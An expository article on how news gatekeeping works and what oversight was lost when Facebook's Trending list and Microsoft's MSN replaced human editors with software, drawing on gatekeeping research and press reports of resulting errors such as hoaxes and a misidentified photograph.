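# What oversight is lost when automated systems replace human editors and reviewers

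## What do editors and other gatekeepers do?

A gatekeeper is a person or system that decides which items reach an audience. Gatekeepers include the editor who picks stories for a newspaper's front page, the social network employee who takes down a post, and the software that ranks a news feed. Selection is unavoidable because people write and film far more in a day than anyone could read or watch. For most of the twentieth century, the gatekeepers of news were people. News sites and social networks have since given much of the job to software, in several cases after removing the people who had done it. Whether any oversight was lost depends on what those people had been doing.

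Editors and other gatekeepers exercise editorial judgment, which means deciding whether, where and how an item should appear. Their decisions to hold items back are the hardest part to study because readers can't see what editors rejected.

### Channels and gates

The theory of gatekeeping began with research on food. During the Second World War, the psychologist Kurt Lewin belonged to a group that studied how households changed their eating habits under scarcity and rationing. According to Transatlantic Perspectives' *Kurt Lewin*, the group looked at how to persuade women, as household "gatekeepers", to cook meats that were less popular, such as liver and kidney. Lewin wrote on food habits in 1943 and returned to the theory in a 1947 article on group life. A chapter of the collection *Field Theory in Social Science* draws on both texts.

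Julian Wallace's *Modelling Contemporary Gatekeeping* (2017) explains the gatekeeping model using the example of food reaching a family's table. The food comes through channels, such as the grocery store or the garden. Each channel has a section for every decision along the way, since someone has to discover the food, buy it and transport it. The entrance to a section is a gate, and whoever decides what enters is the gatekeeper. The same model describes how an event becomes a story in print, with a news item in place of the food, and reporters, agency editors and newspaper editors in place of the household.

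David Manning White, a journalism researcher who knew Lewin from the University of Iowa, took two further points from him in *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted in 1964). One is that anyone who wants to understand a channel must first find out who the actual gatekeepers are. The other is that a gate may be run either by impartial rules or by a gatekeeper with the power to say "in" or "out". This distinction fits automation closely, though Lewin was not thinking of computers. If a company replaces a person with a rule, the gate still lets some things through and keeps others out, but nobody can tell from that alone whether it admits the same things as before.

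### Mr. Gates

The gatekeeper White studied was the wire editor of a morning newspaper with a circulation of about 30,000 in a Midwestern industrial city. A wire editor chooses national and international stories from the copy that news agencies send. White called him "Mr. Gates". He was in his middle forties and had worked in journalism for about 25 years. He was also a convenient choice, since he taught part-time at the university where White worked, according to Reese and Ballinger's *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (2001).

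For one week in February 1949, Mr. Gates kept every piece of agency copy he did not use. At one in the morning, after finishing his pages, he wrote on each piece why he had rejected it, if he could remember. This took him between an hour and a half and two hours a night. White then measured the copy and found that Mr. Gates had used 1,297 column inches, a little over a tenth of the total received, which White gives as 11,910 inches in his table and about 12,400 in his text.

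Mr. Gates gave 1,333 reasons for rejecting stories. In 423 of them, he rejected the event itself as not worth reporting, because the story was "not interesting", dull or trivial, or because there had already been too much on the subject. The other 910 concerned a choice between reports. Of these, 640 were about space or lateness, and another 172 meant that he was waiting for something, usually a later version. The hour mattered a good deal, since a story with a fair chance of the front page at eight in the evening might not be worth the remaining space at eleven.

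White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective", and quoted striking notes that Mr. Gates wrote on stories he turned down, such as "He's too Red" and "Don't care for suicides". Mr. Gates also wrote "B.S." on 18 pieces and "Propaganda" on 16. Reese and Ballinger object that later writers made too much of these notes, and the counts support them, since those two labels together account for under 3 percent of the notes.

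Even the notes about space involved judgment, because Mr. Gates had already given the space to something else. One story shows that a written reason may explain little about a decision. All three agencies sent a report in which an American cardinal, Samuel Stritch, criticised their coverage of the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary. Mr. Gates rejected all three versions but gave a different explanation each time. He rejected the first as propaganda, the second with "No space—pure propaganda", and the third with only "Would pass", meaning that he would leave it out.

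White also questioned Mr. Gates afterwards, and he said that he went for human interest stories "in a big way". That seems to conflict with White's table, which shows that he printed about 7 percent of the human interest copy he received, the lowest rate of any category, compared with 31 percent of the science copy. Some of that gap must come from duplication, because the agencies were all filing on the Mindszenty trial and White counted it as human interest. Even so, nobody would have expected such a low rate from the interview alone.

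### The newsroom around the editor

White studied one man and explained the man's choices by his experiences, attitudes and expectations. Most later research complicates this explanation by also examining gatekeepers' surroundings.

Gieber (1956) wrote that a telegraph editor ideally selects items appropriate to readers' "needs" and uses skill and judgment in passing them on. But according to White's later summary, the editors Gieber studied at 16 Wisconsin dailies were "passive": they made no truly critical examination of the incoming news and had no real perception of their audience. A second study, in Indiana, gave the same result.

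Mr. Gates also had less to choose from than the amount of wire copy suggested, because the agencies sent much the same stories. Reese and Ballinger cite later analyses in which he largely reproduced the mix of subjects that reached him. Whitney (1982) reports a similar finding by Gold and Simmons for 24 Iowa dailies that relied on a single Associated Press circuit. Gold and Simmons ranked subjects by their share of the agency's copy and by their share of what the newspapers used, and the two rankings agreed at 0.915 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is strong evidence that the agency set the proportions, but an editor could match them exactly and still choose carefully among the stories on each subject, such as crime.

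Employers also influence what gets published. In 1955 the sociologist Warren Breed published a study, often cited alongside White's, of how news organisations get reporters to follow house policy. Dimmick (1974), in *The Gate Keeper*, credits Breed with helping to shift the field's attention from the bias of individual editors to the organisations they work in. White had recorded some evidence of this influence. Mr. Gates mentioned, in brackets, that he liked stories "slanted to conform to our editorial policies", but White made little of it.

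Pamela Shoemaker and Tim Vos later arranged these influences in levels. *Reconceptualizing Gatekeeping in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Voinea, 2025) lists them as the individual, the routines of the work, the organisation and the social system. For example, a deadline is part of the routines, and a proprietor's politics is part of the organisation. A single decision can involve several levels. White described one such decision to Reese and Ballinger, from a summer he spent on a copy desk in Peoria. The managing editor noticed that the columns of Westbrook Pegler, an arch-conservative, had been getting shorter. White answered that the cuts removed lines that would offend readers, and pointed to a jibe at the Catholic Church in a city with many Catholics. The editor accepted this. White came to think that his own liberal politics had motivated some of the cuts. Personal dislike, local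 knowledge and a superior's check had all affected the editing, but only local knowledge was a reason he could present openly.

Removing an editor takes away less selection than White's account implies, because the agencies still choose which stories to send. But it also takes away other influences on the decision that the account doesn't suggest would be lost, since house policy, a superior's objections and knowledge of the town all came in through the editor.

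### News values and the gut feeling

If editors in different newsrooms make similar choices, they may be applying common criteria. Researchers call these criteria news values, meaning the qualities that make an event more likely to become news. Galtung and Ruge (1965) drew up the classic list of twelve factors in *The Structure of Foreign News*. They compared the news media to someone turning a radio dial and asked which signals would catch the ear.

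In "The Structure of Foreign News", Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge list twelve factors that make an event more likely to be reported, eight of which they expected to hold in any culture. It helps if an event unfolds between two issues of a newspaper, which is why papers report the opening of a dam and not the years of building. It also helps if the event is large, unambiguous, close to the reader's culture or concerns, in line with what people expect, and yet surprising within those limits. A story already in the news tends to stay there. The eighth factor is balance. An editor who has only foreign stories will accept a minor domestic one that would have been rejected on another day. The other four factors, which they thought important at least in the north-western part of the world, are elite nations, elite people, events that reporters can present as the actions of particular people,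 and bad news.

The balance factor deserves more notice than it usually gets because it makes the value of an item depend on everything else on the page, so no score based on the item alone could reproduce the editor's choice. Galtung and Ruge acknowledged that the proper test of their whole scheme would be to observe journalists at work, and that they had no such data.

In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016), both former journalists, coded 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014 against ten news values they had listed in 2001. Bad news was present in 442 of the stories, surprise in 345 and entertainment in 332; many stories had several values. They then revised the list to fifteen: exclusivity, bad news, conflict, surprise, strong pictures or sound, the likelihood that people will share the story, entertainment, drama, follow-up, the power elite, relevance, magnitude,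 celebrity, good news and the organisation's own agenda. Unlike White, they had no rejected stories for comparison, so they could not show that these qualities were any less common in the stories editors turned down. Harcup and O'Neill grant some truth to "It just is!", the answer journalists often give when asked why a story is news.

For *The Journalistic Gut Feeling* (2007), the Danish researcher Ida Schultz spent three months observing the newsrooms of two national broadcasters and recorded more than 30 interviews. Danish journalists learn five news criteria in training: timeliness, relevance, identification, conflict and sensation. They could recite these on request but hardly ever mentioned them in daily meetings. One editor told Schultz that the criteria were part of the spinal cord and "it's not as if it's a checklist you pull out". He relied on a feeling, based on whether he could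 picture the story and see the headline. Journalists at the meetings could reject an idea without calling it bad, as when they met a proposal about stress among women with silence.

Schultz also noticed choices that the five criteria did not explain. A report on closing petrol stations, finished the day before, still counted as fresh. The editors also wanted a story on a new shopping centre days before it opened, although waiting would have made it more timely. No competitor had run either story yet, so she inferred a sixth criterion, exclusivity, which nobody taught or listed. It does not explain every choice, since the same meeting kept a story on car thefts that was already in the morning papers. But the editor came close to stating it, remarking that the newspapers would cover the shopping centre at the weekend, so "we might just as well be ahead of the game".

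Exclusivity was a judgment that nobody had written down, though an observer could do so after a few months. Other judgments may be harder to write down. A tacit judgment is one that a person can make reliably without being able to state the full rule behind it. Most people can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone from a word or two, but few could write instructions that would let a stranger do the same. The philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins have argued over what kinds of knowledge are like this and why. The definition requires reliability because people can feel certain without being skilled, and reviewers are sometimes inconsistent.

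Data workers have gut feelings too. *The Algorithmic Gut Feeling* (Hartley and Thylstrup, 2024) is a similar study of data workers at a Danish news organisation that was developing AI recommendation systems, and it examines the assumptions they take for granted.

### Software, platforms and users at the gate

By the 2010s, the chain from reporter to wire editor no longer described how most news travelled. Wallace's model has four kinds of gatekeeper: journalists, individual amateurs, strategic professionals such as public relations staff, and algorithms. They differ in what information they can access, how they select from it and where they can publish. A journalist has access to officials and agencies, follows newsroom routines and has an established outlet. An amateur follows personal interests and depends on someone else's platform. The organisation that runs an algorithm determines its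 access to information, how it selects and where the results are published.

Wallace treats the platform as a second gate behind the first. On centralised platforms, whatever the authorised person publishes is visible at once. On others, visibility builds up from many small acts by users, a mechanism Wallace takes from the researcher Aaron Shaw. On the discussion site Reddit, for example, a single vote for an article does almost nothing, but enough votes move it to the top. The platform's owner chooses the mechanism, so users have this power only as long as the owner allows it.

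A small comparison by Harcup and O'Neill suggests that users choose stories differently from editors. Stories about powerful people and institutions made up 216 of the 711 newspaper leads they studied, but only 3 of the 25 news stories that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014. Of those 25, 17 had an element of entertainment. All of these stories had already got past an editor, so users were choosing from what journalists had let through.

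Wallace argued that software can select articles only on what it can read as data. A news aggregator can count how often people read or share an article, but it does not estimate the article's quality, which is hard to reduce to factors. Language models, AI systems trained on text that can read, write and classify it, have removed much of the first limitation, because a program can now process the article itself. Quality is still hard to define, but the difficulty now arises in choosing what the system should optimise. Voinea contrasts editors' professional values, such as public significance and balance, with the measurable stand-ins that AI systems optimise, such as clicks or viewing time. Whoever sets that target, who may well be an engineer, is making an editorial decision.

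Simon (2025), in *Rationalisation of the news*, found that publishers were using AI at every stage of gatekeeping, from finding stories to distributing them, though not equally in every organisation. The study drew on interviews with 143 people at 34 leading publishers in the United States, Britain and Germany, held between June 2021 and January 2024. Much of the AI saved labour on transcription and translation. Some of it found things that people would have been slow to find. For example, one American newsroom trained a neural network to pick out laws hidden inside congressional bills, and then had to assign a reporter to cover them.

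The effect on selection was subtler. At one publisher, platform editors still arranged the stories by hand. Analysts told them when the story in second position was attracting fewer readers than that position should, but it remained "up to them to say that doesn't matter". Interviewees also said that AI recommendations raised click-through by 10 to 30 percent compared with those of human editors. Simon could not check such figures independently, and they measure clicks, which the software was built to increase. He concludes overall that AI gave publishers new ways to pursue the goals they already had, and pushed their work towards what they could calculate and predict. He cautions that interviews record what people say they do, and that an editor may not notice, or may not disclose, how much recommendations influence their choices. Mr. Gates's answer about human interest stories is a reason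 to take that caution seriously. The interviews also ended nearly three years ago, when the systems in use were far less capable.

### Curating, moderating and reviewing

Gatekeepers on today's platforms do several different jobs, and the differences matter when software takes one over.

A curator selects, orders or describes items for a platform's readers. Mr. Gates was in effect a curator, because he started from an empty page and chose a tenth of what arrived. No agency could complain that he had broken a rule by leaving its story out. A moderator decides whether a user's post breaks the platform's rules. Posts usually appear unless somebody or something stops them, and the person who wrote a deleted post may want an explanation. "Reviewer" is a wider term for someone who examines an item or a decision from a colleague, a stranger or a machine, and approves, changes or rejects it.

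A gatekeeper can make two kinds of error. A wrongful removal takes down or blocks an item that should have passed, and a missed violation lets through an item that should have been stopped. At a given level of skill, a stricter gatekeeper misses fewer violations but wrongly removes more items. The balance between these errors also depends on how rare violations are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules, and that a filter catches 90 of them while wrongly removing 2 percent of the rest, or 198 posts. The filter is right about nearly 98 percent of all posts, but its precision, the share of its removals that are correct, is less than a third.

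These calculations assume that someone knows which posts should have passed. When the rules are written down, people can at least argue about that. There is often no agreement about what belongs on a front page, so a curator's errors are hard to count. Mr. Gates admitted a mistake ("I missed this one") in only one of his 1,333 notes.

A person is in the loop when a decision does not take effect until that person has made or approved it. Mr. Gates was in the loop for every agency story on his pages. A British journalist told Simon that a speaker of the language checks an automatic translation before the newspaper publishes it, and that person is in the loop too. A moderator who hears appeals against automatic deletions is not in the loop for those deletions, because the system has already removed the posts. An analyst who samples last month's decisions to see how many were wrong is not in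 the loop either. Both can correct errors only after the errors have had some effect. Someone who approves several hundred items an hour without reading them is still in the loop, because the term refers to a person's position in the process, not their attention.

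## What happened when Facebook removed the editors from its Trending list?

Trending was a short list of news topics that Facebook showed beside its main feed from January 2014 to June 2018. Software found the topics and a team of curators checked them until Facebook dismissed the curators on 26 August 2016. Within three days, a false story appeared on the list. Facebook changed several things at once, and other people continued to screen the list, so the episode is not a clean test of what happens when editors are removed.

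### What the curators did

The fullest account of the work is a letter that Facebook (2016) sent to John Thune, chairman of the US Senate's commerce committee. In July 2014, six months after Trending launched, the company contracted with the consultancy Accenture to hire reviewers, known internally as news curators. Software queued topics that showed a sudden rise in posts. It also took headlines from news sites, so an event could enter the queue before many users were discussing it. A curator then accepted each topic or set it aside for up to a day.

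About two-thirds of the topics that curators set aside matched no particular event. For example, people post about #lunch every day around noon. Other topics duplicated something already on the list. For instance, curators removed "Argentina/Paraguay" and kept "#CopaAmerica".

Estimates of how much junk the software produced vary widely. Writing for Facebook in *Information About Trending Topics*, Osofsky (2016) said reviewers rejected about 40 percent of the queue. Eleven days later, the company told Thune that it could be as much as half. Former contractors gave higher figures in Slate's *How Facebook's Trending News Feature Went From Messy to Disastrous* (2016). One recalled rejecting four or five topics for each one the team published, and another thought that about 20 in every 50 were real news. Rejected topics could return to the queue within hours, so the contractors may have counted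 some junk more than once.

For each topic they accepted, curators wrote a short description and chose a category such as sports or science. Osofsky wrote that they had to support the description with reporting from at least three outlets on a list of more than a thousand. If five of ten major outlets were leading with the story, curators marked it "national", and if all ten were, they marked it "major", which made it somewhat more likely to appear. They used a higher level only for the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels. Software then personalised the list for each user.

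Curators sometimes corrected the software's mistakes. When a towelette from the missing Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 turned up in Australia, the software proposed "Western Australia" as the topic, and curators substituted the name of the flight. They also added "Ferguson", after a police shooting in that Missouri town in 2014, because the software at the time did not handle subjects well when they stayed at a very high volume. The addition may have come late or reached few people, since Ingram (2016), in *Why Getting Rid of Human Editors Won’t Solve Facebook’s Bias Problem*, recalls that most users saw nothing about Ferguson in Trending but plenty about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity stunt.

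### How much was written down

Facebook had written much of this down. On 12 May 2016, a few hours after the Guardian obtained a leaked copy, the company published its Trending Review Guidelines. They run to 28 pages, according to Maisto (2016) in *Facebook Shares Trending Guidelines, Amid Reports of Bias*. Vice's *Facebook Has Posted Its Internal Trending News Guidelines* notes one difference between the versions: BuzzFeed News had replaced Yahoo News among the most trusted sites.

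Curators could set a topic aside for six reasons: it matched no single event, duplicated another topic, was a junk hashtag, was more than two days old without new developments, had too few sources, or came from a hoax or satirical source. According to TechRaptor's *Facebook Releases Trending Topics Guidelines After Accusations of Bias*, Facebook told curators to use the last two reasons rarely and recommended asking a copy editor first. Curators were to accept topics by default, and The Awl's *If You Trend It, They Will Click* quotes an instruction to assume that every waiting topic was a real event until proven otherwise. It also quotes an instruction for when the basketball player LeBron James appeared in the queue before a game. Because he had not done anything yet, the curator should set a short timer and check again.

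A second leaked Facebook document, *In the Story*, covers a panel of selected posts on each topic's page. It has thirteen steps and target times, which range from one minute for celebrity gossip to three to five minutes for a major news story. Its central rule is that a publisher must be part of the story, not merely reporting on it, and it illustrates this with pairs of examples. Rolling Stone did not qualify when it published an article about rapes at the University of Virginia, but it did when it retracted the article.

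A newcomer could learn much of the job from such examples. For cases they didn't cover, Facebook told curators to ask a copy editor or a shift leader. These cases included a public figure without a verified page, a publisher with an unclear role and a post more than three days old. The written rules therefore depended on senior staff for the hard cases, and in August Facebook dismissed the copy editors along with the curators. It is less clear how well asking senior staff worked in practice. In Digiday's *Confessions of an ex-Facebook trending news curator*, a former curator complained that quotas left little time for discussion and that asking an editor's opinion felt like bothering them.

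### The allegation of bias

On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported former curators' claims that colleagues routinely kept conservative stories, even popular ones, off the list and that curators had orders to insert other stories. Facebook's first answers were inconsistent. Gizmodo's *Facebook Admits Its Trending Section Includes Topics Not Actually Trending on Facebook* recounts that one vice president denied that the company inserted stories artificially. Two days later Osofsky acknowledged that some topics came from news sites' headlines rather than users' conversations.

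Thune demanded an explanation, and Facebook investigated itself. It interviewed every current reviewer and some former ones, examined more than 600 decisions about the people and subjects named in the press, and analysed over 3,000 decisions from the previous 90 days. It classed topics as liberal or conservative by the declared politics of the people posting about them, and found that curators had approved both at virtually identical rates. It also reported that they had accepted Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, as a topic more than 160 times.

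That last number means little without the number of times they turned him down. The comparison of approval rates is better evidence, but it covers only the months just before the inquiry, and Facebook could not reconstruct reliable logs from before December 2014. The comparison might also miss a double standard in checking, because a story that needed extra sources would still count as approved if curators eventually accepted it. The curator Digiday interviewed did not consider the bias systemic, but said that 90 percent of the team identified as liberal and that a story from a site like Breitbart needed more supporting sources than one from a liberal publication.

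The inquiry did find a rule that could have kept conservative stories out without any political motive. Until July 2015, curators could not accept a topic unless its first twelve posts included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified page. In April 2015 a curator recommended a hidden-camera video by the conservative comedian Steven Crowder to colleagues as "news we need". The curator held it back because the accompanying posts were not good enough and one article suggested the video was months old, and Crowder never made the list. Facebook conceded that the rule may have blocked or delayed topics that the mainstream press was not covering.

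Although it had found no systematic bias, Facebook promised Thune that it would stop using the list of ten outlets, the list of a thousand and the headline feeds. In a footnote, it also promised to remove unreliable sources as a reason for rejection, because this gave reviewers more discretion than it had intended. So by late May 2016, three months before the dismissals, Facebook had decided to drop both its written definition of a trusted outlet and its written rule for rejecting unreliable sources.

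### The change of 26 August

Facebook announced in *Search FYI* that people would no longer write descriptions for Trending topics. Users would see only a topic, such as "NASA", and the number of people discussing it, and software would choose an article and excerpt it. Facebook said it wanted to cover more topics in more countries, and that it was making the change sooner than planned because of feedback earlier in the year. People would still confirm that each topic matched a real event, but they would make fewer individual decisions.

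The curators learned at four that afternoon that they had been dismissed and had to leave the building by five, according to Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news*. Quartz counted 15 to 18 of them. Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously* quotes a passage from The Atlantic that credits Quartz with a count of 26, including 19 curators and seven copy editors. The lower figure may leave out the copy editors. Quartz described the replacements as engineers, while Facebook told Slate only that the new team had "an emphasis on operations and technical skillsets".

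*Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, a Washington Post article available from the Daily Herald, shows that the new team also had different instructions. The old team had to verify topics independently, for example by checking Google News. The new team had to accept any topic with three recent articles from any source, or with one recent article and five related posts. The old team could also reject the article that the software picked if it was biased, irrelevant or clickbait, while the new team did not vet the links at all.

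### The Megyn Kelly story

That weekend the topic "Megyn Kelly" appeared on the list. Users who hovered over the name saw an article from the site Ending the Fed, which falsely claimed that Fox News had thrown out Kelly, one of its presenters, for supporting Hillary Clinton. The Washington Post traced the article's origins in a piece that Gadgets 360 republished as *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*. Ending the Fed had copied a post from National Insider Politics, which had taken it from a third site, Conservative 101. The three-paragraph original cited only a Vanity Fair article about the struggle within Fox to keep Kelly. According to The Atlantic, the false story received 200,000 likes.

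Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016) reports that the story was posted on Saturday, The Atlantic reports that the topic trended from Sunday evening to early Monday, and the Post saw it disappear at about 9:30 on Monday morning, Eastern time. These accounts are consistent if the article appeared a day before the topic started trending.

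Facebook explained that people on its review team accepted "Megyn Kelly" as a topic because there were enough relevant articles and posts, then removed it after a second look because the story was inaccurate. Under the new test, a topic could have passed with three copies of the same rumour.

Other complaints that weekend were about tasteless topics and miscategorized ones. The topic "#McChicken" led to a video of a man having sex with a sandwich, and Facebook defended including the topic, saying it reflected a real event. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Trending News Is A Total Mess* found the singer Beyoncé listed under politics because of a performance at an awards show.

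### The Washington Post's count

As part of a larger audit of Trending, the Washington Post logged every news story that trended on four Facebook accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September 2016. The team stored hourly readings in a database (Ingram, 2016, *Facebook Still Has a Fake News Problem*).

The Post found five stories that were indisputably fake and three that were profoundly inaccurate, or about one every two working days. One story about the new iPhone's magical features came from a site with "fakingnews" in its address. Another was a tabloid article that claimed the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a controlled demolition. A third came from SportsPickle, a well-known satirical site. Press releases, blog posts and links to the iTunes store also trended regularly.

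The Post reasonably regarded its count of eight as an undercount, because Facebook personalised the list and nobody was recording it at night or at weekends. But the Post did not report how many stories it logged in total, so its figures give no error rate. The count shows that false stories kept appearing after Facebook removed the editors. Nobody had made a similar record before August, so the count can't show how many more there were than when the editors were in place.

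### Repairs and closure

Facebook next changed the software. Until January 2017, heavy engagement with a single post or article could make a topic trend. After that, the system looked at how many publishers were posting articles on the same subject, according to Cathcart's *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (2017). Cathcart suggested that this might help keep out hoaxes. Facebook also put a publisher's headline under each topic and ended personalisation. In May, Facebook's *Update on Trending* (2017) confirmed that the company had not brought back a list of approved outlets.

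In June 2017, the weakness of counting publishers became clear when Trending featured a report that NASA was about to announce the discovery of alien life. The report came from a video on an unofficial YouTube channel using the name of the hacker group Anonymous. *Alien Life Story Proves Facebook ‘Trending’ Section Needs Better Curation* (Hackett, 2017) points out that several established outlets had repeated the claim, some sceptically and some not. The headlines were accurate in that someone using the Anonymous name had made the claim, but an editor might still have judged that the story did not deserve one of the two places in the science section.

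Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. It had automated the list to take it worldwide, but Hardiman (2018), in *Removing Trending From Facebook*, wrote that Trending had reached only five countries and supplied under 1.5 percent of publishers' clicks on average, and that people had found it less and less useful. Hardiman did not say when the loss of interest began, so the closure is weak evidence about the effect of dismissing the editors. The curator interviewed by Digiday had predicted the closure in August 2016, reasoning that users would notice the drop in quality.

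### What each change can explain

Facebook replaced its Trending editors with another group of people and gave the new group less to do. People still approved topics, and according to Slate, the algorithm that suggested them was apparently the same one as before. The popular version of events, given in the BuzzFeed News headline *Facebook Eliminates Human Trending Topic Editors And Replaces Them With An Algorithm*, is therefore misleading.

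Automating the descriptions caused more of the damage than is usually recognized. Kelly was in the news that week, so a curator could have accepted her name as a topic and written an accurate sentence about the Vanity Fair report. The software instead attached a very poor article. Some of the Post's examples look similar. The new iPhone, the September 11 attacks just before their anniversary and the Buffalo Bills football team were all plausible topics, but the articles attached to them were the problem. Curators also had to read about an event and find sources for it before they could describe it, and Facebook lost that check when it automated the descriptions.

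The looser instructions explain why the first reviewer approved the Kelly topic. Even an editor as experienced as Mr. Gates would have had to approve it if he had followed them. Facebook's staff did recognise the story as false on a second look, although journalists were by then pointing this out in public. This suggests that the first reviewer lacked a reason to check the story more than the ability to do so. The Post also put most of the blame on the guidelines.

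The effect of losing the journalists themselves is much harder to isolate, because their instructions changed on the same day. The closest thing to a comparison is in Slate's interviews. Facebook had tested the simplified list while the curators were still there, and two of them said it greatly reduced their control over stories and sources. One said they could only approve or reject what the software offered, and recalled that test users' feedback was overwhelmingly negative. This suggests that the design would have done harm even with the old staff, though the complaints he described were about missing context, spelling mistakes and wrong numbers, not hoaxes.

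Adam Schrader, who worked on the team for four months until the dismissals, argued the opposite in Digiday's *‘A petri dish of bullshit’*. He said fake stories reached the queue almost daily and the journalists used their news judgment to keep them off the list. Facebook had told Thune that curators rarely rejected topics for hoax sources. Both accounts could be true if curators recorded a different reason for rejecting most hoaxes, such as too few sources.

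Gizmodo named the preference for certain outlets among the safeguards that had kept fake news out, but Facebook had promised in May to stop using its outlet lists. If it did so promptly, the journalists worked without them for up to three months. No comparable scandal broke in that time, but this is only mild evidence that Trending stayed clean, since the Post had not yet started counting. In Belanger's *A Laid-Off Facebook News Curator Reveals What Fueled 'Trending' Topics*, a former curator said the team always checked whether enough media outlets were covering a topic. Curators who knew the press could probably do that from memory. Their successors, who had neither the lists nor the same experience, counted articles "from any source". An approved list would probably have stopped Ending the Fed, and a journalist with permission to check might have too, so losing both safeguards may have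 mattered more than losing either one.

Some causes lay outside Trending. Partisan sites were producing false stories for an election year, users were sharing them, and Facebook relied on those same users to flag them. BuzzFeed News' *How Facebook Fell Into A Fake News Trap Of Its Own Making* judges that policy a failure. These causes explain why reviewers had so much to catch, but not why they stopped catching it in late August, because by Schrader's account the fake stories had been arriving all along.

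## What happened when software chose, illustrated and summarised the news?

Facebook kept people checking its Trending list after it dismissed the editors. But other companies have let software choose stories, pick photographs or write headlines, often with nobody checking each item first. The best-documented case is MSN, Microsoft's news site, which republishes articles from other outlets and shares the advertising revenue with them. Apple, X and Google have since added software that rewords the news after journalists have written it.

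### MSN's editors

In late May 2020, contract editors in the United States and Britain learned that software would take over their work at the end of June. They picked stories from partner outlets, rewrote headlines, chose photographs and arranged the page. According to *Microsoft sacks journalists to replace them with robots*, a Guardian report reprinted in The Irish Times, the British team also avoided untrustworthy stories, encouraged a spread of political opinion and highlighted interesting articles from smaller outlets.

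Software was already doing part of this work. *Microsoft is cutting dozens of MSN news production workers*, a Seattle Times report reprinted by The Chronicle, quotes an American contractor who said the job had been "semi-automated for a few months". The British team had tried AI on quieter sections such as property and cars, where it sometimes chose stories that did not suit the section. *27 jobs lost at PA as Microsoft cancels contract to use AI* (Tobitt, 2020) quotes a British journalist who did not know how anyone would program one of the team's rules. The team could not use pictures of terrorists, crime scenes or anything graphic, because the page opened with the browser and a five-year-old might see it. That doubt was reasonable in 2020, but today's AI models can process photographs and could probably apply much of the rule.

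Reports differ on how many people lost their jobs. The Seattle Times counted roughly 50 contractors from three staffing agencies, and Tobitt counted 27 journalists at PA Media, the news agency that had edited the British site since October 2018. PA Media was not one of the three agencies, and ITPro's *Microsoft to replace journalists with AI* lists the groups separately, so the total for the two countries was about 77, although Gizmodo included the 27 in the 50. Six weeks later Microsoft also cut dozens of full-time MSN staff, many of them senior, according to Government Technology's *Microsoft Moves Away from Human Editors, Shifts to AI*. The Guardian later wrote of "hundreds" of dismissals without giving a breakdown, a figure that could be right if it includes teams in other countries. CNN's figure of more than 800 is the number of editors MSN employed in 2018, not the number it dismissed.

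### The wrong singer

In early June 2020, MSN ran a story about the singer Jade Thirlwall's reflections on racism. Software illustrated it with a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, the other mixed-race member of Thirlwall's band, Little Mix. Thirlwall complained on Instagram about "ignorant" media. She had no way of knowing that software had picked the image. Company sources revealed this to the Guardian, whose report The Irish Times reprinted as *Microsoft’s robot editor confuses mixed-race Little Mix singers*.

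MSN's contract editors still had more than three weeks left to work and could have checked the picture, but MSN had stopped having them review the software's choices before publication. A picture editor could have compared the name in the caption with the name in the headline. People make this mistake too, and Thirlwall wrote that it happened to the two singers "ALL THE TIME". But an attentive editor might have taken extra care because the story was about racism, where the error would do more harm than in a concert review.

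MSN's software then rated stories about the mix-up as interesting to readers, and staff had to delete them. When the Guardian was about to publish its own report, Microsoft told staff to watch for it and delete it if it appeared. Microsoft also warned them that the software might overrule them and try to publish the article again. Computer Weekly's *Artificial ignorance* presented this warning as something that had happened, but the Guardian did not report that the software had overruled staff. Even so, staff could act only after publication and could not be sure that a deletion would last.

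Readers would not obviously have gained from the deletions. An error by a news site is news, and the instruction to remove coverage of it protected Microsoft. This was house policy of the kind Breed described in newspapers. The software was not following it, so on this one point it arguably served readers better than the people did.

According to a former employee quoted by Government Technology, the few editors left in July were there mainly to prevent further gaffes.

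### MSN's failures in 2023

In August 2023, MSN published a guide to Ottawa that ranked the city's food bank third among 15 things to do. The entry ended: "Life is already difficult enough. Consider going into it on an empty stomach." According to CTV News' *Microsoft removes article recommending 15 things to do in Ottawa*, the line probably came from the charity's website, which asks readers to imagine facing life's challenges while hungry. The guide also illustrated an Ottawa Senators hockey game with a picture of an arena in Dallas. An editor might have needed local knowledge to notice the wrong arena, but anyone who read the food bank entry would have seen the problem. A newspaper columnist and a podcast host were among the first to point it out, on social media.

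Microsoft told CBS News, in *Microsoft pulls computer-generated article that recommended tourists visit the Ottawa Food Bank*, that it had produced the guide by combining "algorithmic techniques with human review" and had not used a language model. It later told MobileSyrup that the cause was "human error". The food bank's communications manager did not believe that a human editor had seen the line about the food bank. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Microsoft AI Recommends Food Bank as Tourist Attraction, Sparks Outrage* (2023), also states that there was no human review, but an AI system wrote the entry, and it gives no reason for contradicting Microsoft. If Microsoft is right, the reviewer either did not read the guide or did not object to it, and Microsoft has not explained which.

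The next month MSN carried an obituary of a former basketball player under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". The Independent's *AI article announcing former NBA player's death brands him 'useless'* quotes the obituary as saying that Hunter had "handed away" after playing in "67 video games". A program seems to have swapped words for supposed synonyms, turning "passed" into "handed" and "games" into "video games". According to Advocate Channel, the article came from an outside site called Race Track, so MSN's failure was in accepting an article that an editor would have stopped on the headline alone. The technology site Futurism spotted it first, and Microsoft removed it.

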